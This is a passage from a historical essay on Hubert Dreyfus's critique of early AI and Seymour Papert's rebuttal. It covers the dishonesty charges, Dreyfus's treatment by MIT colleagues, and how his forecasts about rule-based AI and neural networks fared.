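Papert then asked whether Mac Hack was one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had said would have to wait for a different kind of computer. If it was, then Dreyfus's method had already led him to a wrong conclusion, and nobody could say where to trust it. If it was not, because the program was not a champion and didn't think like a person, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded when they hoped for ordinary competence.

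This argument works well against the claim that the boundary "is near", but it is less fair about the standard of success. Dreyfus had not invented that standard, since Simon had forecast that a computer would become world chess champion.

Dreyfus later acted on the complaint about old programs, though he may not have accepted it. His 1972 book has a chapter on work from 1962 to 1967, with long discussions of programs by Daniel Bobrow, Thomas Evans and Ross Quillian. Papert had named all three among the researchers Dreyfus ignored even though they worked within ten miles of him. Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, and Papert had cited it as a machine that uses a loose expectation about a whole story to interpret the parts. Dreyfus objected that, by Bobrow's standard, a machine would understand English if it was told "You are on" and then answered "Yes" when asked whether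 it was on.

### The charges of dishonesty

Papert's last chapter, "Liars?", mostly defends Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of keeping silent about his chess program's failures and then giving the impression that his chess forecast had almost come true. Dreyfus cited an October 1962 article by Herbert and Peter Simon. He said it announced a program for "highly creative" chess end games and mentioned without emphasis that the program depended on continuing checks.

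Papert found that Dreyfus had misread the Simons' article. The "program" was a set of rules for people to follow, and the Simons had tried it on middle-game positions, taken from chess books, in which one side can force checkmate. The article states the role of checks in four places.

Papert also noticed that Dreyfus, a few pages after accusing Newell, Shaw and Simon of silence, quoted "Newell, Shaw, and Simon themselves" calling the existing chess programs mediocre. The quotation came from a report of February 1963, only four months after the article. Dreyfus did contradict himself, but this helps Simon less than Papert thought. Dreyfus's bibliography lists Newell as the report's only author, so the quotation is evidence only of Newell's candour.

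Even so, the accusation of concealment fails. One would not expect an article about how people find checkmates to report a computer program's defeats. Dreyfus repeated the charge in 1972 and defended it in a note. He quoted the Simons' conclusion that expert players find combinations because they use "powerful selective heuristics", and he objected that they had generalized from a few special situations. That is a reasonable criticism of their published inference, but it does not show that they hid anything.

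Papert's complaints about shortened quotations hold up against the text of the alchemy paper, but they don't always help his side. Dreyfus quoted Norbert Wiener as saying that chess machines could match the textbook replies to a master's moves until some point in the middle game. He left out the next sentence, in which Wiener warned that "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". The omission made Wiener look more credulous than he was. But Papert headed this passage "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates", which weakens his complaint as a defense of Wiener.

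Papert was right to object to how Dreyfus quoted Ashby on the "new" proof in geometry. The proof compares an isosceles triangle with its own mirror image. If AB equals AC, then triangle ABC matches triangle ACB, so angle B equals angle C. Dreyfus said that a naive reader would think the theorem important, and he cut a sentence in which Ashby praised the proof's simplicity, calling it ingenious but so simple that it takes about three lines.

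Yet Dreyfus also cut the end of the passage, where Ashby said that the proof must count as "settling forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new". That claim is much grander than anything Dreyfus quoted, and it is wrong, because the proof was some 1,600 years old. By Papert's account, no computer had found it either. Minsky had worked out a set of rules for proving theorems, and researchers at a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College tried them by hand and got the proof. As the story spread, people described the rules as a program, and then the program as a computer that had invented something. Papert told this story to show that Dreyfus had not read the original papers carefully, but it is also a good example of the myth-making that Dreyfus complained about.

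Dreyfus kept both shortened quotations in his 1972 book but made one small change. In 1965 he had written of the "antiquity and triviality" of the proof, and Papert had scolded him for confusing simplicity with triviality. In the book he wrote "antiquity and simplicity". He also thanked Papert in the acknowledgements, among the readers who had weeded out mistakes and made the book harder to dismiss.

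### Knowledge, size and the body

In ridiculing Dreyfus, Papert often claimed more than he had shown. He compared Dreyfus to people who try to square the circle and wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong". Yet he did not dispute the figures on machine translation, and he granted that efforts to translate Russian had run into difficulties.

A more serious weakness is Papert's confidence about what would work. He held that intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on that knowledge, not from some special property of the brain. If so, an intelligent program has to be large, and neither the failures nor the successes of small programs prove much. Papert had no large program to offer as evidence, and he admitted that basic questions about searching, ambiguity and mutually dependent variables were unsolved. By his own classification, those are theory barriers, which money and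 programmers may not be enough to remove.

Papert spent little time on phenomenology. His main point was that our impressions of our own thinking are a poor guide to how it works. When we look at a clear blue sky, for example, we see no trace of the separate cells in the retina. This is a fair warning against concluding that a chess player's brain isn't searching just because he doesn't notice it. Papert also credited Merleau-Ponty with insight into the faults of crude behaviourist models of people, but thought this irrelevant to robots because computers need not follow those models. Dreyfus believed that computers would inevitably have similar faults, since they work only on determinate data. Papert called this a pun. The symbol "x" is definite to a program even when the number it stands for is unknown.

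Papert noted that Dreyfus gave two reasons why people can do what computers cannot: their brains process information in special ways, and they have bodies. He said he would concentrate on the brain. This was reasonable for the alchemy paper, where Dreyfus had declined to defend the idea about bodies. But one of the 1967 articles Papert was answering is called "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and in 1972 Dreyfus devoted a chapter to the argument.

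## The lasting hostility, and whether Dreyfus was vindicated

Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, confirmed this. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out cue words in what people typed. Weizenbaum openly disagreed with Dreyfus about AI, but he thought the shunning was childish and "not the way to treat a human being". He made a point of eating lunch with Dreyfus where the others could see them.

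Both recollections appear in Daniel Crevier's history *AI: The Tumultuous Search for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1993, about 25 years after the events. By then Weizenbaum had fallen out with many of the same people over his own book, so he may have remembered their worst behaviour. Still, he had no obvious reason to invent a story in Dreyfus's favour. The boycott was also incomplete. Dreyfus came to play Mac Hack in early 1967, and in 1972 he thanked Papert for helping to remove mistakes from his book.

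The hostility to Dreyfus's ideas lasted longer. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quoted a 1989 speech in which Terry Winograd, who had written one of the MIT laboratory's most celebrated programs, said the atmosphere there had for twenty years been "overtly hostile to recognizing the implications of what he said". Minsky, who ran the laboratory, said of Dreyfus and other philosophical critics that "they misunderstand, and should be ignored". In McCorduck's history, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading builder of programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, dismissed the phenomenology Dreyfus offered: "That ball of fluff. That cotton candy!"

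Most researchers ignored *What Computers Can't Do* when it appeared in 1972, though a few wrote critical reviews. One researcher told McCorduck that Dreyfus was "too silly to take seriously", and she asked in her history why, if he was so wrong-headed, AI people had not tried harder to contradict him. Papert had tried in 1968 but never finished his rebuttal.

The AI researcher Yorick Wilks did publish a reply, which the historian Judith Grabiner describes in *Computers and the Nature of Man* (1986). Dreyfus had argued that nobody could program a computer to think as people do, because nobody understood how people think. Wilks answered that we understand it so poorly that our only way to tell that other people think is the Turing test, that is, conversing with them. This is a fair reply to someone who says that a machine could pass the test without thinking, but Dreyfus was arguing that no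 programmed computer would pass it.

### Why researchers were so hostile

McCorduck and Crevier both blamed Dreyfus's tone. McCorduck wrote that his derisiveness had "estranged anyone he might have enlightened". Crevier thought that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved accurate and perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if he had put them less aggressively. Simon had warned Dreyfus in the 1960s that people bitten by his "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back.

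Dreyfus's tone explains much of the anger, but Crevier's claim that politeness would have led researchers to act on his criticisms sooner is harder to believe, because even a courteous version of the alchemy paper would have told them to give up their main method. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that it is false, and morally wrong, to regard people as information-processing machines. He was an insider with a famous program, yet Grabiner reports that his book provoked outrage and attacks on his scientific competence. McCorduck recalled suggesting in print that he had turned to moralizing because he could no longer do science. Weizenbaum was hardly gentle himself, and his arguments that AI could bring about another Holocaust especially offended her. Still, his case suggests that anyone who rejected AI as a whole could expect personal criticism.

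Each side mocked the other. At a panel in Berkeley in May 1976, McCorduck opened by comparing philosophers who say machines cannot think with the nineteenth-century physicians and philosophers who said women could not. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious, though by her account all the panelists had a cordial dinner together afterwards.

Feigenbaum's remark suggests a second explanation, the difference between phenomenology and engineering. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, made the point more usefully in Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I.* (1985). He said that philosophers' theories "aren't algorithmic at all", whereas computer scientists want to know "what's first and what's second". Dreyfus had described abilities such as fringe consciousness without giving a procedure that a programmer could try. This may be why so few researchers engaged with his 1972 book. It explains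 much less of the anger at the alchemy paper, which contained little phenomenology.

Dreyfus's charges of dishonesty better explain the early anger. He had accused named people of hiding their failures, and Papert gave a chapter to defending Simon. In the introduction to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert mentioned that people had told him not to bother, because others really had made false claims about AI. So some of the people he talked to thought Dreyfus had a point about the field, even if he was wrong about Simon.

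Researchers also had their young field's reputation to protect, and some accounts say Papert arranged the chess game hoping to restore it. Dreyfus felt threatened as well. According to Science 85, some of his MIT students also studied with Minsky, and they told him that the philosophy he taught was out of date because AI was about to solve the problems of perception and understanding. As a follower of Heidegger, Dreyfus concluded that if they were right, his own school was wrong.

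### Schank, Wilensky and a twenty-year bet

By the 1980s AI researchers had to explain why their hope of extending programs from small artificial worlds to the real one had failed. Winograd's program SHRDLU, for example, could discuss and rearrange simulated toy blocks, and could even learn the name of a new shape, but it could not handle anything else.

Schank was among the most vigorous in pointing out that failure, yet he dismissed Dreyfus as "a mystic". He told Science 85 that somebody was always standing around saying that a thing was impossible, "so you do it". He added that people have algorithms "one way or another" and that he wanted to find out what they are. But the dispute was over whether people's everyday skills depend on algorithms of the kind Schank could write down. Dreyfus insisted that the intuition he meant was "everyday, non-mystical". He and his brother Stuart thought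 that beginners follow rules and that experts, after long experience, simply see what to do.

Robert Wilensky, who headed the AI laboratory at Berkeley, had a better objection. He accepted that some things are easier to formalize than others, and he was interested in how far researchers could go, but he could not see why anyone should "say at this stage that it's going to fail". Dreyfus preferred to ask why anyone should assume that it would work. But someone who announces that a method must fail needs an argument, while researchers can try it without being sure it will work.

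Dreyfus admitted that he was taking the bigger risk, since optimists could always say they needed more time. He said he "would be willing to bet" that the matter would be settled within twenty years, either because researchers were clearly on the right track or because nobody was interested any more. He suspected that they would have stopped trying. Nobody seems to have accepted the bet.

Twenty years later, in 2005, neither had happened. Researchers were still working, though they had lost some of their ambition. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, as saying that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". McCorduck was promoting a new edition of her history on a San Francisco radio show when Dreyfus phoned in, delighted that the best entrant in a Pentagon-sponsored race for driverless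 cars had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. She remembered him offering this as proof of what machines could never do, but in 2005 several cars finished the course.

### Were the forecasts too early?

Dreyfus was right that the researchers' forecasts were much too early. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, Kasparov had never lost an official match until then. Simon's forecast about theorems missed its deadline too. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. But the conjecture was more than a century old, and the two mathematicians devised the proof themselves and had the computer check its many cases.

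Dreyfus's own forecasts have a mixed record.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | Not by 1967; in 1976 a computer checked the cases in a proof that two mathematicians had devised |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant developments in chess and everyday language must wait for an entirely different sort of computer | Digital computers mastered chess and learned to translate well |
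| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved "within a generation" | In 1982 Minsky called it one of the hardest problems in science |
| Dreyfus, 1985 | Within twenty years the matter will be settled, probably because people have given up | Unsettled in 2005, with research continuing |
| Dreyfus, 1992 | The attempt to build general intelligence from facts and rules will be over by 2000 | Largely right; most researchers turned to other methods |
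| Dreyfus, 1992 | Neural networks will probably fail too | They became the dominant method after 2012 |

Pessimistic predictions about AI in the 1980s were no more accurate than the optimistic ones of the 1950s. In 1985, Science 85 reported that many AI researchers thought it would take hundreds of years for computers to handle every problem that people can.

In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called Dreyfus's 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient". They credited him with good reasoning as well as good guesses, especially about computers' trouble with ambiguous language. They thought he went wrong when he pushed his predictions to extremes, as when he wrote that the boundary might be near. In their view, the researchers of 1965 had grounds to doubt an outsider but should have admitted that he might be right and watched for further cycles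 of success, excitement and stalling.

A commenter on their article called Dreyfus a stopped clock, arguing that he said "never" to everything and so there was nothing to learn from the times he was right. This objection fits his later habits better than it fits the alchemy paper. In 1972 he mistook a pause in Mac Hack's progress for a limit, and he made much the same mistake with the driverless cars. But in 1965 he had explained where programs would get stuck and why, so readers could learn from his reasons as well as his conclusions.

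### Were explicit rules enough?

Dreyfus's strongest claim to vindication is that programmers could not produce general intelligence by writing down facts and rules. In the 1970s, researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, but the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped that cataloguing ten million facts would be enough.

Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to record the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers have. In the 1980s he began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down even such facts as that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. One of Lenat's own examples shows the difficulty. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", readers know that "it" means the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", they would know that "it" meant the window.

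Dreyfus argued that adding facts would make this problem worse. A program with more facts has more to search through before it finds the relevant ones, while a person who knows more about a situation usually finds them faster. This is a better argument than the one about the racetrack, because it compares how people and programs change as they learn and doesn't require either to be infallible. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed that finding the relevant facts had become a bigger problem as the stores of knowledge grew. They wrote that AI researchers had expected time to prove Dreyfus wrong, but "time was on Dreyfus's side as well".

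By 1992 Dreyfus claimed less than he had in 1965. He wrote that rule-based AI had reached a dead end "for the time being at least", and that no one had proved it impossible. This caution was wise because, as Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950, we can never be justified in saying of laws of human behaviour, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

### Could digital computers do it?

Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. Neural networks running on them succeeded at everyday activity without exact rules, for which he had judged digital computers unsuitable. Deep Blue, which won at chess largely by searching through moves, was weaker evidence against him because he had conceded that the obstacle in chess was practical.

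A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different numerical strengths. A programmer supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs instead of writing rules. After each example, a training procedure adjusts the strengths slightly to bring the network's output closer to the right one. Dreyfus described NETtalk, an early network that learned this way to read English text aloud. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training its speech was easy for listeners to understand. When researchers retrained it from different starting strengths and examined the results, they found no consistent set of features that it used to pronounce words.

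Dreyfus welcomed this as evidence that a skill need not rest on a theory. But NETtalk also resembles the sealed computer Papert imagined in 1968, whose program sorts blocks by a rule that nobody watching can state. Dreyfus had been right to doubt that people could write the rules down, but a digital computer could still perform the skill, as Papert had argued.

Dreyfus did not expect neural networks to get far. A network has to extend what it learns to new cases as a person would, and he saw no reason to expect that it would. He told a story, without giving a source, about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden in a forest. In the story, the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to tell the weather. He concluded that neural networks were probably "getting [their] deserved chance to fail".

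He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the results of its actions. A backgammon program had already reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Dreyfus called the method "a small step in the right direction", but he thought limits on computer memory and ignorance about the brain made much progress unlikely in the foreseeable future. Within his lifetime DeepMind, a London company, was using self-play to build programs that beat the best human players of Go. McCorduck describes a successor to these programs, AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game and became the strongest player of both Go and chess.

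In 2007 Dreyfus said of AI researchers, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." McCorduck wondered whether Dreyfus was joking. His claim was reasonable if it referred to the attempt to build general intelligence from explicit rules, but it was badly timed as a judgment of AI as a whole, since neural networks took over the field a few years later.

Dreyfus could still have defended his position by arguing that intelligence requires a body. In a paper of the same year he argued that a program with human-like intelligence would have to model our needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. That may be true of a machine meant to experience the world as we do. But his 1965 judgments were about tasks, such as translating and recognizing patterns, that programs without bodies now do well.

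### Did Dreyfus change the field?

McCorduck did not think Dreyfus had been vindicated. She wrote in her history that AI researchers had come round to some of his views piecemeal, as they struggled with particular hard problems, and that this progress "owes nothing to Dreyfus". She was no friend of his, but Dreyfus agreed with her about neural networks. He wrote that the approach was inspired by what would become neuroscience, not by philosophy. It went back to work by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949 and Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s, before the alchemy paper. He also noted that the US Department of Defense had spent five years and $500 million on projects such as a self-steering truck without getting close to its goals, and had then moved most of its AI money to neural networks.

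McCorduck's "nothing" is too strong. Winograd brought Heidegger into his computer science courses, and in his 1989 speech he said that some of the new work at the MIT laboratory seemed to show the influence of Heidegger and Dreyfus. He meant programs by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played computer games by responding at each moment to the immediate situation, without keeping an internal model of the whole scene. Dreyfus therefore had some influence at the laboratory where researchers had shunned him, but on a line of work separate from the neural networks that later dominated AI.

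### The quarrel revived

By 2026 the story of the lunches was circulating again on social media, in faculty meetings and in newsletters sceptical of educational technology. In these versions Dreyfus is a prophet who saw the truth about AI sixty years ago and suffered for it. Stager and Martinez replied in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, which they addressed mainly to teachers. They took Papert's side and repeated his complaint that people praise Dreyfus because they like his conclusions.

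McCorduck recalled that in the 1980s Vartan Gregorian, the head of the New York Public Library, gave a party for Dreyfus. When she asked why, Gregorian said that he was a Romantic and liked the idea that machines would never be interchangeable with humans.

Stager and Martinez argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking the limits of current knowledge for permanent ones. Their example is face recognition, which Dreyfus had thought required all three of the abilities he denied to digital computers. They also warn that people who treat the present failures of language models as permanent are repeating his mistake. They grant that he was right about how hard it is to formalize tacit knowledge, but think his critique applies at most to the rule-based AI of his day.

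They are right that how colleagues treated Dreyfus has no bearing on whether his arguments were sound. They are less convincing when they suggest that Papert may have risked more by writing his memo than Dreyfus lost when colleagues stopped eating lunch with him, because Papert was defending the prevailing view at one of the most powerful laboratories in the field. They also say that Dreyfus's mistake encouraged people to stop working on solvable problems, but they name no one who stopped.
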